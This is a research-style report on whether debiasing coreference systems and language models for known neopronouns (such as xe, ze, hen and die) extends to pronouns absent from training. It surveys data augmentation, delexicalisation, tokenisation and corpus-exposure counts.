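# Testing whether gender debiasing extends to pronouns a model has not seen

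## Neopronouns and the gap that debiasing tries to close

A neopronoun is a recently coined third-person pronoun, such as *xe*, *ze* or *thon*, used for a person in place of *he*, *she* or *they*. Most language software was trained on texts in which these words rarely occur, and it tends to handle them worse than *he* and *she*. Debiasing here means changing a system so that it handles people's pronouns equally well. Developers can do this for particular pronouns by adding them to the training data. But people keep coining pronouns after training ends, so developers need a separate test to find out whether the debiasing also works for those.

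### Pronoun sets and the people who use them

A neopronoun is a word invented to serve as a pronoun. In *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, Renström (2025) distinguishes it from a nonbinary pronoun, which is a pronoun for people who do not define themselves as a woman or a man. Many nonbinary people go by singular *they*, but English speakers have used it since the late 1300s, so it is not a neopronoun. Swedish *hen* is both a neopronoun and a nonbinary pronoun. Van Boven, Du and Nguyen explain in *Transforming Dutch* (2024) that the Dutch gender-neutral pronouns *hen* and *die* are existing words with a new use, while *dee* is newly coined.

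Nobody coins just one word, because English grammar asks for several forms. A pronoun set holds all the forms of one pronoun. Here is the *xe* set beside the familiar *he* set:

| Grammatical role | *he* set | *xe* set | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | he | xe | Xe wrote the letter. |
| Accusative (object) | him | xem | I met xem yesterday. |
| Possessive before a noun | his | xyr | Xyr coat is blue. |
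| Possessive standing alone | his | xyrs | The blue coat is xyrs. |
| Reflexive | himself | xemself | Xe introduced xemself. |

The Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey that one volunteer runs for people who do not fit neatly into "woman" or "man", had 43,096 usable responses. Three quarters of the respondents were happy with *they*, 8.8% with *xe*, and 32.9% ticked or typed in at least one neopronoun. Respondents find the survey through social media and are mostly 30 or younger, so these shares are weak evidence about nonbinary people in general. *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* (The Trevor Project, 2025) reports a lower share. Of 12,174 transgender and nonbinary people in the US aged 13 to 24, 10% named a pronoun outside *he*, *she* and *they*, most often *it* or some variant of *xe* or *ze*.

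Misgendering means referring to a person in words that do not match their gender, whether on purpose or by accident. Among young people in the Trevor Project's survey, 11% of those whose pronouns were respected by many or most people around them had attempted suicide in the past year, compared with 17% of the rest. The difference remained after adjustment for age, sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity, but it is still an association, and young people whose pronouns are respected may well have kinder surroundings in other ways too. Unfamiliarity plays a part in misgendering. Renström cites research in which only about a quarter of American English speakers knew *ze* as a nonbinary pronoun, and some readers mistook it for a typing error.

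### How a coreference system loses a person

Software can make much the same mistake in coreference resolution, the task of deciding which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. The test set that Gautam, Steuer and colleagues built for *WinoPron* (2024) includes the sentence "The counselor informed the patient that xyr qualifications were in psychology." A coreference system has to find the mentions, or referring expressions, which here include *the counselor*, *the patient* and *xyr*. It also has to link the mentions that refer to the same person, in this case *xyr* and *the counselor*. If the sentence were about *xyr* insurance, *xyr* would refer to the patient instead. Readers can't tell this from the grammar, so they rely on knowing whose qualifications are likely to come up.

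An unfamiliar pronoun can make a coreference system fail at detecting mentions or at linking them. If the system does not recognise *xyr* as a mention of a person, it loses the information that the text gives about that person through the pronoun. If it recognises the word but links it wrongly, it attributes a fact about the counselor to the patient. Coreference resolution is usually one component of a larger system, so these errors affect that system's results. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2021) gives the example of a search engine that ranks pages partly by how often they refer to the person in the query. A page about someone who uses *xyr* would rank too low because the engine would miss half the references.

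Cao and Daumé also measured how often systems detect a pronoun, whether or not they link it correctly. They ran five English systems on 95 documents by or about trans people, drawn from Wikipedia, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction. Every system found at least 95% of the *he* and *she* pronouns and between 85% and 97% of the *they* pronouns. The best system found 25% of the neopronouns, and two systems found none. In a sentence about a contest winner named Vasold, who goes by *ze*, one system treated *ze* as someone other than Vasold and another missed the pronoun.

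Those five systems date from 2010 to 2017, but newer systems have the same problem. Gautam and colleagues wrote 360 sentence templates and filled each with *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* forms in turn, which gave 1,440 test sentences. Each sentence offers two people to choose from, so linking the pronoun at random would be right about 50% of the time. Two dedicated coreference systems from 2023, LingMess and CAW-coref, did well on *he* and *she*, scored near chance on *they*, and fell far below chance on *xe*. The *xe* result suggests that the systems mostly left the pronoun unlinked.

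In the same experiment, however, FLAN-T5, a family of general language models tuned to follow written instructions, showed no large difference in accuracy between the four pronoun sets, and its largest versions had the best overall scores. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the tuning, which included coreference tasks, may have let the models apply the skill to new pronouns. They did not test that explanation, but the result shows that a system can be good at coreference without a wide gap between *he* and *xe*.

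The best current language models make few mistakes with singular *they*, at least on short texts. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models whether *they* in 174 Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, against 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. Long texts seem harder. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering, found so many errors with *they* that it left neopronouns for later work. Dedicated coreference systems also still have advantages over language models. Hartmann notes that they clearly won a 2025 competition in multilingual coreference, and that one of them took 16 minutes to process data that took a language model about a day and a half.

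When writing text, language models can misgender people who use neopronouns. In an example from *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), the prompt states that Aamari's pronouns are *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself*, but the model answers with "he". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) compared a range of models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. Most recognised *he* and *she* best, then *they*, then *xe*, *ze* and *ey*, and did worst on *ae*, *co*, *e*, *thon* and *vi*. Doing well on one neopronoun, such as *xe*, therefore does not guarantee doing well on another, such as *thon*.

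### Stereotyped links and unequal performance

In coreference research, "gender bias" often means a tendency to link *she* to the nurse and *he* to the carpenter whatever the sentence says. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the WinoBias test to detect this tendency. Its 3,160 sentences describe people in 40 occupations, with stereotypes based on US labour statistics (90% of nurses in those figures were women). The correct link matches the stereotype in some sentences and contradicts it in others. Since the pronoun's gender never determines the right answer, a fair system should do equally well on both kinds. The three systems that Zhao and colleagues tested scored on average 21.1 F1 points higher when the correct link matched the stereotype. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of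 correct links it finds.

They then removed most of the difference by adding a copy of the training texts with male and female entities swapped, hiding people's names, and replacing the word vectors (the numerical representations of words that the system starts with) with a version that other researchers had stripped of many gender associations. On the harder type of WinoBias sentence, the gap for their neural system shrank from 26.6 points to 1.1. Its score on ordinary coreference data fell only from 67.7 to 66.3.

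None of this involves *xe*. A system could treat male and female nurses equally, pass WinoBias, and still fail to resolve any neopronoun. A system could also resolve *xe* as often as *he* on average and still favor male carpenters. Zhao and colleagues warn that their test can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

People confuse the two faults because swapping pronouns in training texts, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), can be used against either, and either can cause a wrong answer. Gautam and colleagues dealt with this by counting an error as biased only if the model could resolve the same pair of sentences with some other pronoun, which rules out sentences that are too hard for the model. From here on, "debiasing" means closing the gap in performance between *he* and *xe*. Removing stereotypes is a separate aim, and success at it is very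 little evidence of how a model handles pronouns outside the *he* and *she* sets.

### Why a fixed list is never finished

Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022) argue in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* that a system should handle more than the neopronouns already in circulation. It should also "allow for novel pronouns at any point in time". Linguists traditionally treat pronouns as a closed word class, which rarely takes in new members, unlike open classes such as nouns and verbs. But Lauscher and colleagues point to people who derive a pronoun from a noun, as in *star/starself*, or build one from an emoji, a number or their own name. The supply of possible sets therefore has no obvious end, and pronouns begin to behave like an open class. Training on *xe*, *ze* and a dozen other sets can close the gap for those pronouns, but does not by itself close it for pronouns coined later.

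They searched about 127 million lines of Reddit text from 2010 to 2021 for words ending in *-self* or *-selves*. After they filtered out the standard pronouns, 9,075 different forms remained. This total is weak evidence because many of the forms were not pronouns (*non-self* is a term from Buddhist philosophy, and *tomyself* is a typo). The distribution is more informative. *Themself* occurred 24,697 times and *xemself* 24 times, while most forms, such as *peachself*, occurred once.

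The Gender Census offers more direct evidence, because it asks people which pronouns they want. In 2025, respondents typed in 2,259 different sets that were not among the survey's options, about one for every 19 people. Preferences also change over time. The share of respondents who wanted *ze/hir* fell from 13.1% in 2015 to 3.2% in 2024, while *star/star* drew 3.5% in 2025, the year it became a tick-box option.

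Not everyone would call this an open class. *Beyond She and He* (Jäggi, Gygax and colleagues, 2025) restates the usual view in linguistics that pronouns are function words in a fixed paradigm, and that such paradigms change slowly. It also reports the argument that the variety of new pronouns may keep any one of them from catching on. The census figures are consistent with this view. Of the 2,259 typed-in sets, 1,760 came up only once, and coining a pronoun does not mean other people will use it. As a claim about English grammar, the open-class argument probably goes beyond the evidence.

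The engineering problem, though, arises as soon as some people use pronouns missing from the developers' list, and 9.0% of the census respondents typed in at least one set that the survey had not offered. Any one of these sets may be very rare in text, but the failure can recur in every document about a person who uses it.

Lauscher and colleagues also showed how heavily a coreference system can depend on the exact words it has seen. They trained a system on ordinary English text, then replaced every pronoun in the test texts with a tag for its part of speech. Average F1 dropped from 80.6 to 59.4. A single new pronoun would lower the score less, since the tags also replaced *I* and *you* and don't look like English words. Still, a system that had learned mainly from the surrounding sentence should have lost far less.

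Van Boven and colleagues tested whether debiasing a Dutch coreference system with some pronouns also helps it with others. They tried both CDA and delexicalisation, which replaces each pronoun in the training texts with a tag for its grammatical role. If a developer retrains an English system on texts full of *xe* and *ze*, and its scores on those pronouns rise, two explanations fit equally well. The system may have learned only two more words, in which case every new pronoun will require more retraining, and the people who use it will have to wait. Or it may have learned something more general, for instance that an unfamiliar short word in a pronoun's position can refer to a person already in the text, in which case the same retraining would also help people whose pronouns do not exist yet.

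## What each debiasing method could carry over to a new pronoun

A neural language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Layers of weights shared by all words then combine the embeddings of a passage. In a coreference system, a final component scores the possible links between mentions. Retraining on *xe* can change its embedding, the shared weights, or both. When the system later reads *thon*, it uses the shared weights but not the embedding of *xe*. So a debiasing method can help with a pronoun outside its training data mainly by changing the shared weights, and only if the change does not depend on recognizing a trained pronoun.

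### Counterfactual data augmentation

CDA began as a remedy for stereotypes. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) defines it as pairing each training text with an altered copy. When a system is trained on the same sentences with *he* and with *she*, relying on the difference does little to improve its predictions. With neopronouns the aim is nearly the reverse, because the developer wants the system to learn that the particular word *xe* is a pronoun.

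The procedure that van Boven and colleagues used for Dutch has four steps:

1. Find every third-person singular pronoun by its part-of-speech tag, a label for its word class.
2. Replace it with the form of the new pronoun that has the same grammatical role.
3. Replace names with numbered placeholders and gendered nouns with neutral ones (*mother* becomes *parent*), so that nothing else in the text points to a gender the pronoun no longer matches.
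4. Train on the rewritten texts, keeping the original coreference annotations. Nobody has to annotate anything again, since a new pronoun does not change who is who.

Here is one of their sentences in English, with *xe* standing in for the Dutch pronoun:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Before | After his recovery, he finds his wife and his mother in Folkestone. |
| After | After xyr recovery, xe finds xyr person and xyr parent in Folkestone. |

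"Xyr person" is a mistake that arose because the Dutch word *vrouw* means both "woman" and "wife", and the rule applied the wrong sense. Such errors were rare. Van Boven and colleagues checked 1,111 replacements by hand and found 17 wrong. In English, a word-for-word list fails because *her* has more than one replacement. *NL-Augmenter* (2021), a collection of programs for altering text, gives the example "She had her friends tell her about the event", where the first *her* must become *xyr* and the second *xem*. Zhao and colleagues used part-of-speech tags to decide such cases.

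If the rewritten texts contain "Noa says xe will be late," a model that learns only the word *xe* from this sentence will be no better at handling "Noa says thon will be late."

The broader lesson, that an unfamiliar word in this position may refer to a person, would help with *thon* but is harder to learn correctly. In "Noa says dinner will be late", *dinner* is in the same position but does not refer to Noa. Linking every word in that position to a person would cause new mistakes in ordinary text, so a system also needs some sign that *thon* isn't an ordinary noun. If *xe* is the only new pronoun in the training data, the system can get the right answers by memorising it, without learning to use such a sign. A developer could make memorising less useful by using hundreds of pronoun sets or inventing a new set for every document. Van Boven and colleagues used two pronouns in their main debiasing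 data, *hen* in half of the documents and *die* in the other half.

There is direct evidence that CDA changes how a model represents the trained word. Talat and Lauscher (2022), in *Back to the Future*, took the language model RoBERTa and trained it further on Wikipedia text in which *xe* forms replaced all *he* and *she* forms. They then compared the pronouns' embeddings with that of the word *person*. Their measure uses cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

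*d* = (average similarity of the *he* and *she* forms to *person*) − (average similarity of the *xe* forms to *person*)

Before the extra training, *d* was positive for almost every combination of the model's layers, meaning that *he* and *she* were closer to *person* than *xe* was. Afterwards, *xe* was closer for almost every combination. Talat and Lauscher fed each word to the model without a surrounding sentence, so they measured the word's representation, not how well the model would resolve it in a text.

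Talat and Lauscher also tried a lighter method, in which they froze the original model and trained only small extra layers. *Xe* still moved towards *person*, though less. Its original embedding could not change in this version, so the extra layers must have caused the shift. These layers process every word, but they can still respond to *xe* in particular, so the shift may not reflect the general kind of learning. They measured no other neopronoun, but suggested using a similar approach for others, which would mean more training for each.

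Teaching a system one new pronoun can take very little text. In *Computer, enhence*, Björklund and Devinney (2023) trained Swedish part-of-speech taggers, which label each word with its word class, on texts in which the neopronoun *hen* replaced some of the gendered pronouns. Van Boven and colleagues report that having *hen* in about 2% of the training sentences was enough to remove the gap between it and the gendered pronouns. But the test also used *hen*, so the result doesn't show whether the taggers could handle a pronoun they hadn't seen. If anything, learning this fast fits the narrow explanation, in which a tagger that can already handle *han* ("he") and *hon* ("she") only has to learn to treat *hen* the same way.

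A side result of the Dutch study suggests that coreference training can carry over to a pronoun missing from that training if the underlying language model has already learned the pronoun. Van Boven and colleagues trained one version of their coreference system only on texts in which *hen* and *die* had replaced every third-person singular pronoun. Although these texts never used *hij* ("he"), the system correctly resolved 86.9% of the *hij* pronouns in the test, almost as many as the 88.4% resolved by a system trained on ordinary text. The researchers credit pretraining, the earlier stage in which the language model learned from large amounts of general text.

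A newly coined pronoun has no such history. CDA should therefore help most with new forms that the model already represents much like a pronoun, perhaps because they resemble one, and least with forms unlike any in its training data. Van Boven and colleagues expected no improvement on pronouns outside the debiasing data, because CDA trains the system on the exact forms, and they found a small gain.

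Research on grammar learning gives some further reason for doubt. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) tested whether models could learn how a new word behaves from sentences that show it only indirectly. They failed on some grammatical phenomena, even where the inference seemed manageable for a person. The experiment did not include new function words, the class that pronouns belong to, so its results apply to neopronouns only by analogy.

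### Delexicalisation

Delexicalisation replaces pronouns with tags, which removes the words that a system could memorise. Lauscher and colleagues used one tag for personal pronouns and another for possessives. Van Boven and colleagues used separate tags for subjects, objects and possessives, because Dutch pronouns take different forms as subject and object. After the replacement, *he*, *xe* and a newly coined pronoun all look the same. The system has to identify who is meant from the rest of the text, so in principle the method suits any form, including an emoji used as a pronoun.

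Lauscher and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy this would cost. They used OntoNotes 5.0, an English collection of news, telephone conversations, weblogs and broadcasts with coreference annotations, and replaced 98,677 pronouns in it. The system that did so badly on tagged test texts had never met the tags in training, so they also trained one on tagged texts. The scores are F1, averaged over three standard coreference measures:

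| | Test texts with ordinary pronouns | Test texts with tags |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts with ordinary pronouns | 80.6 | 59.4 |
| Training texts with tags | not tried | 76.4 |

The 76.4 is a good result, because the system loses only 4.2 points even though its input doesn't show which pronoun was used. The loss might well be smaller if the tags replaced only third-person pronouns. Lauscher and colleagues concluded that a system of this kind would represent neopronouns the same way as established ones.

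That conclusion holds only if somebody replaces the neopronouns with tags before the system reads the text. The test texts behind the 76.4 contained no pronouns. Real texts contain *xe*, so the relevant combination for them is in the lower left of the table. Van Boven and colleagues made the same criticism and then tested that combination in Dutch. Delexicalisation did not bring performance on *hen* and *die* close to performance on *hij*, and it did little for newer pronouns.

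Delexicalisation replaces pronouns with tags during training, in the hope that the system will learn to treat any word in a pronoun's position as a pronoun. This could fail because the tag always marks a pronoun, so the system can learn to rely on the tag and use position no more than before. The tags then act like two or three very common pronouns with odd spellings. Real texts contain no tags, and *xe* still has its old embedding. On this account, delexicalisation has the same weakness as CDA with a short list of pronouns, and it lacks CDA's advantage of showing the system real forms.

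A developer could also insert the tags at test time, and 76.4 would then be the relevant figure, but another program would first have to find the pronouns. A part-of-speech tagger is the obvious candidate, but Swedish taggers had trouble with *hen* until Björklund and Devinney retrained them. Using a tagger would therefore only move the problem of the unseen word from the coreference system to the tagger.

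Software doesn't have to identify unfamiliar pronouns on its own if people supply their pronouns themselves. Lauscher and colleagues mention this possibility for software that interacts with its users, which could handle pronouns by simple replacement at the moment of use. Given the full set of someone's pronoun forms, a program can replace each one with a tag or a familiar pronoun, however unusual the form is. This doesn't work when a search engine processes a page about someone who has never given it their pronouns.

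### Tokenisers and embeddings

Part of the trouble with neopronouns starts with the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, the units that have embeddings, before the model processes it. Many language models use byte-pair encoding. To build the vocabulary, a program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large body of text, and joins them into a new piece. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size.

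The tokeniser merges letters that often occur together, so *he* soon becomes one token. The letters of *xem* rarely occur together, so the tokeniser may leave the word as *x* and *em*. The tokeniser can still process any new pronoun, but the model receives it as fragments whose embeddings were learned from other words. *Do They Understand Them?* still named this as a cause of poor pronoun handling in 2025.

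In *Tokenization Matters* (2023), Ovalle and colleagues tried two fixes. One adds every form of the neopronoun to the vocabulary as a single token, so that *xem* is one token, like *him*. The other retrains only the model's embeddings. They reasoned that a model which uses *he* and *she* correctly has already learned how pronouns behave and needs only a suitable embedding for the new word.

Their training texts came from a set of Wikipedia biographies, 462,345 of which contained *he* or *she* forms. They used CDA to replace between 10% and 50% of these with *xe* forms. With the 50% mixture, the repairs raised the share of cases in which a model kept to *xe* from 14.1% to 58.4%. The model had 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and it still went wrong in about two cases out of five.

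The training texts and the test both contained *he*, *she* and *xe*, so no neopronoun was held out. The method also starts from a list of pronouns, because someone has to choose which words get their own token. It should barely change performance on *thon*, because the tokeniser treats that word exactly as before and the shared weights stay the same.

*Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning* (2024) reports an experiment related to embedding repair. It added invented French nouns to small language models and updated only the embeddings. After one or two examples of a noun in one kind of grammatical agreement, the models got its gender right in another kind. So a model can apply what it learns about a new word to sentences unlike the examples. But each noun needed its own examples, so a system might learn from a handful of sentences to use *xe* correctly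 everywhere and be no better at using *thon*.

The Dutch data do not fit neatly with the idea that splitting is the main problem. Van Boven and colleagues found that their tokeniser kept *hij*, *zij* ("she"), *hen* and *die* as one token each, and their system still did much worse on *die* than on *hij*. They also trained the system on six neopronouns, one at a time. The forms that the tokeniser split into more pieces tended to be the ones it learned most efficiently:

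| Neopronoun, from most to least efficiently learned | Tokens |
|---|---|
| *zhij* | 3 |
| *dij* | 2 |
| *dee* | 2 |
| *nij* | 2 |
| *vij* | 1 |
| *zem* | 1 |

*Dee* and *vij* make the best comparison, since the system did about equally well on both before debiasing and clearly better on *dee* afterwards. Six words are too few for a firm conclusion, and *zhij* is a blend of *hij* and *zij*, which may matter more than its being split into three tokens. Even a single-token pronoun may not be new to the model. This tokeniser had a multilingual vocabulary, and *zem* is the Slovak word for "earth", so the token may already have had a meaning that debiasing had to override.

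The tasks also differ. Ovalle and colleagues studied models that generate text, and a model that writes *xem* in pieces has to produce every piece correctly, whereas a coreference system only has to recognise the word. Splitting a pronoun quite possibly does more harm in writing than in reading. If so, giving each pronoun form a single token would be a sensible fix for chatbots but a poor one for coreference systems.

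### A model that leaves room for new pronouns

The methods so far add new pronouns to a system that was built without them. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2025) proposes a probabilistic model that allows for new forms from the start. For each person, the model stores probabilities for the pronouns and names others might use, and it does not derive the pronoun from the person's appearance or name. A speaker in the model begins with general expectations about pronouns and more specific ones about each individual, and updates them after hearing somebody refer to that individual or being corrected.

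The model builds on the Chinese restaurant process, a standard statistical tool for data with an unknown number of categories. It is named after the image of customers who either join an occupied table or sit down at an empty one. After *n* observations, of which *n*ₖ belong to category *k*, the next observation falls into category *k* with probability *n*ₖ/(*n* + α), and into a new category with probability α/(*n* + α). A larger α makes new categories more likely. The probability of a new category shrinks as observations accumulate but never reaches zero. With α = 1, it is 10% after nine observations and 1% after 99.

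Jacobs and Grobol use a more elaborate version with several levels, so that speakers also pick up expectations from their communities. Its categories are communities, and pronouns are like words in a document. A new pronoun is an extra item in the vocabulary. Someone with many friends who use neopronouns would start with more even expectations and adapt faster, while someone with rigid expectations might keep using the wrong pronoun for a long time.

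The paper defines the model's variables and how they depend on one another, but it does not test the model on data, in simulation or against another system. The model also covers a different part of the problem from coreference resolution. It describes how a speaker chooses a pronoun for a known person, and it learns from pronoun uses that the speaker has already connected with that person. A coreference system fails to make that connection with *xe*. The model could still be useful in a chatbot that keeps a record of its users' pronouns, where one correction might be enough to update the record.

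### Debiasing work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods than CDA include preference training, which teaches a model to prefer some answers over others, and steering, which alters its internal activity while it runs. Both usually rely on examples, and if all the examples contain *xe*, it is again unclear whether the change would carry over to *thon*. Putting examples of a new pronoun in the prompt avoids retraining, but the pronoun is then no longer unseen.

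*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) continues the older line of work on gender bias, and *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) continues the newer one. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) includes among proposed remedies fine-tuning models to use particular neopronouns, such as *xe* and *ze* in English and *hen* and *die* in Dutch. No debiasing study found from these two years reports a score for a pronoun left out of training, though one may exist. The Dutch experiment of 2024 is still the only direct test found.

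Research on stereotypes offers a close parallel. *BiasEdit* (2025) removes stereotyped associations by editing a language model, and its evaluation includes a test with synonyms of the original words that played no part in the editing. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotyped version of a sentence, so 50 is ideal. The paper concludes that the method works on the synonyms in most cases. Its results for gender are less encouraging:

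| Model | Gender score before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 52.53 | 52.53 |
| Gemma-2B | 51.79 | 51.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.20 | 58.17 |
| Llama3-8B | 45.37 | 49.19 |

Only Llama3's score moved closer to 50. Two models' scores hardly changed, and Mistral's ended up much further from 50 than it began. Most of the scores started near 50, which left little to improve. A new pronoun should be harder than a synonym, because a synonym is an established word that the model knows from pretraining.

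### Predictions for an untrained pronoun

The predictions below assume that the new pronoun appears in an ordinary text, without examples or an explanation.

| Method | What the system mainly learns | Prediction for an untrained pronoun | Test on a left-out neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA with a few pronoun sets | That these forms refer to people | Little gain, except perhaps for forms that resemble known pronouns | Yes, by van Boven and colleagues: small gain |
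| CDA with very many or invented sets | Possibly that an unfamiliar word in a pronoun's position can refer to a person | Larger gain, with a risk of false links to ordinary nouns | None found |
| Delexicalisation, real pronouns at test time | That the tags refer to people | A gain for any form if the system learned from position, almost none if it learned the tags | Yes, by van Boven and colleagues: little gain |
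| Delexicalisation, tags at test time | To resolve a pronoun without seeing its form | A gain for every form that the tagger recognises | None found |
| Own tokens and embedding-only training | Embeddings for the listed forms | Almost no gain | None found; Ovalle and colleagues tested only *he*, *she* and *xe* |
| Jacobs and Grobol's probabilistic model | Which pronouns go with which person | Can adopt any form, once someone has connected it with the person | None; no experiment of any kind |

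## Deciding which pronouns count as unseen

A pronoun can be missing from one stage of a language model's training but common in another. The Dutch system that van Boven and colleagues trained without *hij* still resolved *hij* well, because its language model had learned the word in pretraining. Calling a pronoun "unseen" therefore means little unless the researcher says which stage it was missing from. In this report, "exposure" means any contact a model has had with a pronoun form before the test sentence.

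### The stages of exposure

A pronoun can appear at five stages of building and using a language model. Developers first build the tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of text, then pretrain the model on general text. Task training teaches the model coreference resolution, using documents in which annotators have marked which words refer to the same person. Debiasing adds more documents, such as the rewritten texts of CDA. Finally, a chatbot user can put the pronoun in the prompt, either by declaring it, as in the Aamari example from *Do They Understand Them?*, or by giving examples of its use.

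| Stage from which the form is absent | What a good score on the form then supports |
|---|---|
| Tokeniser training | The system can cope with a pronoun that has no token of its own |
| Pretraining | The system can handle a pronoun that its language model never met in general text |
| Task training | The system can resolve a pronoun that no annotated document contained |
| Debiasing data | Debiasing with other pronouns helps this one too, if the score was lower before |
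| Prompt | The system needs no explanation or example of the pronoun |

The claim a test can support depends on which stages of training the pronoun was absent from. Testing whether debiasing carries over requires at least a held-out pronoun, which is a pronoun set that researchers keep out of the debiasing data and use only for testing. Researchers compare the score on the held-out pronoun before and after debiasing. Pretraining is the same in both cases, so it can't produce a gain by itself, but it may make the gain possible. Suppose that debiasing with *ze* raises the score on *xe*, and that *xe* appeared a few thousand times in the pretraining data. The debiasing has then carried over to a rare pronoun, but it may not carry over to one that somebody coins next year. To test that, researchers need a form that is absent from every stage of training.

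Some researchers already report the stage at which the test data depart from the earlier data. In *The SlayQA Benchmark of Social Reasoning*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) put neopronouns into questions about everyday situations. They published a card, based on an existing taxonomy of generalisation research, with a box for this stage. They put the change between pretraining and testing, since they did no further training. The card has no box for how often the pronouns had appeared in the model's training data.

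The prompt also affects whether a pronoun counts as unseen. In *MISGENDERED*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023) asked language models to fill in a missing pronoun after a sentence that declared the person's pronouns. Average accuracy on neopronouns was 4.8% when the prompt declared two forms and 9.4% when it declared all five. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 16.5% to 64.7% when the prompt also contained 20 solved examples that used pronouns other than the one being tested. The tested pronoun was absent from the examples but present in the declaration, so it would be wrong to simply call it "unseen".

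### Counting forms in open corpora

The direct way to check exposure in pretraining is to search the text. This works for the few large corpora that are open to the public, such as C4, the collection of web pages behind the T5 models, and Dolma, which adds code, Reddit posts and academic papers and was used for the OLMo models. Bunzeck and Zarrieß looked up eight neopronoun sets in both:

| Pronoun | Subject form, C4 | Subject form, Dolma | Reflexive form, C4 | Reflexive form, Dolma |
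|---|---|---|---|---|
| *he* | 144,202,977 | 965,297,366 | 22,378,650 | 134,674,595 |
| *she* | 92,421,725 | 544,245,250 | 11,941,936 | 63,594,961 |
| *e* | 213,797,769 | 240,457,628 | 1,017 | 2,341 |
| *co* | 83,935,707 | 199,206,147 | 51 | 193 |
| *vi* | 10,139,390 | 12,534,070 | 0 | 49 |
| *ae* | 3,910,812 | 4,135,288 | 28 | 161 |
| *xe* | 1,148,568 | 2,134,212 | 155 | 626 |
| *ze* | 1,618,896 | 1,793,116 | 387 | 1,695 |
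| *ey* | 869,765 | 1,691,904 | 1,017 | 2,341 |
| *thon* | 872,654 | 992,499 | 36 | 248 |

In Dolma, *he* is about a thousand times as common as *thon*. But by these figures *e* is more common than *he* in C4, which can't be true of the pronoun. *E* is also a letter and *co* a prefix, and nearly all of the hits must come from such uses. The documents Hossain and colleagues looked at from their own counts include a sign company's list of service areas, where "CO" stands for Colorado, and a text about the letter *e*. *Thon* has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it is also the French word for tuna.

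Reflexive forms are more informative, because few people would write *xemself* except as a pronoun. Dolma has about seven cases of *he* for every *himself*, but about 3,400 cases of *xe* for every *xemself* and over a million of *co* for every *coself*. If writers used the *xe* forms in the same proportions as the *he* forms, the 626 cases of *xemself* would imply about 4,500 uses of *xe* as a subject pronoun. The same calculation with the possessives *xyr* and *xyrs* gives about 12,500. By either estimate, under 1% of the 2.1 million hits for *xe* would be pronouns. These estimates are rough because they miss spelling variants such as *xir*, and some hits will come from lists of pronouns rather than sentences about a person.

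Published totals for whole pronoun sets need checking too. Hossain and colleagues give 552.7 million for *he* in C4 and describe it as a number of documents. Bunzeck and Zarrieß's word counts for the five grammatical roles add up to the same figure if *his* counts twice, once for each role it fills. The total therefore probably counts words rather than documents, and some of them twice. For *xe*, the same sum gives 1.4 million, but Hossain and colleagues report 2.5 million.

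### Separating pronouns from other uses

Part-of-speech tags can help separate a word's use as a pronoun from its other uses. Van Boven and colleagues used them to search SoNaR-1, the million-word Dutch corpus on which they trained their coreference system, and found no gender-neutral pronoun or neopronoun used as a third-person singular pronoun. This method works well for *die* and *hen*, whose ordinary uses are in a tagger's training data. It is less reliable for *xe* or *dee*, because a tagger that wasn't trained on the pronoun may label it a noun or a name, and the search would then miss the uses it is meant to find.

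The alternative is to read a random sample of hits, since the top search results, from which Hossain and colleagues took their excerpts, may not be typical. A sample can show that most hits are not pronouns, but it can hardly show that none are. If none of *n* randomly chosen hits is a pronoun, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 300 hits with no pronouns, up to 1% of all hits could still be pronouns, which for *xe* in Dolma is 21,000 cases.

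Almost no pronouns count as unseen. Of all the forms that Bunzeck and Zarrieß looked up, only *virself* was missing from C4, and it appears 49 times in Dolma. Bunzeck and Zarrieß take the presence of reflexives as confirmation that the data contains pronoun uses, which seems right, at least if lists of pronouns count as uses. Many English neopronouns also aren't new. *Thon* dates from the late 19th century and *ey* from 1975. However rare *xe* and *thon* are, they can't count as unseen in pretraining for any model pretrained on Dolma.

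Social IQa, the set of 37,588 questions from which Bunzeck and Zarrieß made their test, contains no neopronouns except one *e* that is probably a typo. For a model pretrained on Dolma and then trained on Social IQa, *xe* would be rare in pretraining and absent from task training.

Small amounts of exposure can matter, so counting how often a pronoun appears in the training data is more useful than recording only whether it appears. In *COGS* (2020), a benchmark for understanding words in new grammatical positions, all three tested models did clearly better with 100 training examples per word than with one. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found that models that match images with captions were most accurate on combinations fully seen in training, less accurate on partly unseen ones, and least accurate on fully unseen ones.

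### Words that already mean something else

An existing word can be used as a new pronoun. In SoNaR-1, *die* occurs 7,282 times, including 5,268 as a relative pronoun ("who" or "which") and 1,995 as a demonstrative ("that"). All 290 occurrences of *hen* are plural and mean "them". A model trained on these texts has seen both words, but not as singular pronouns for a person.

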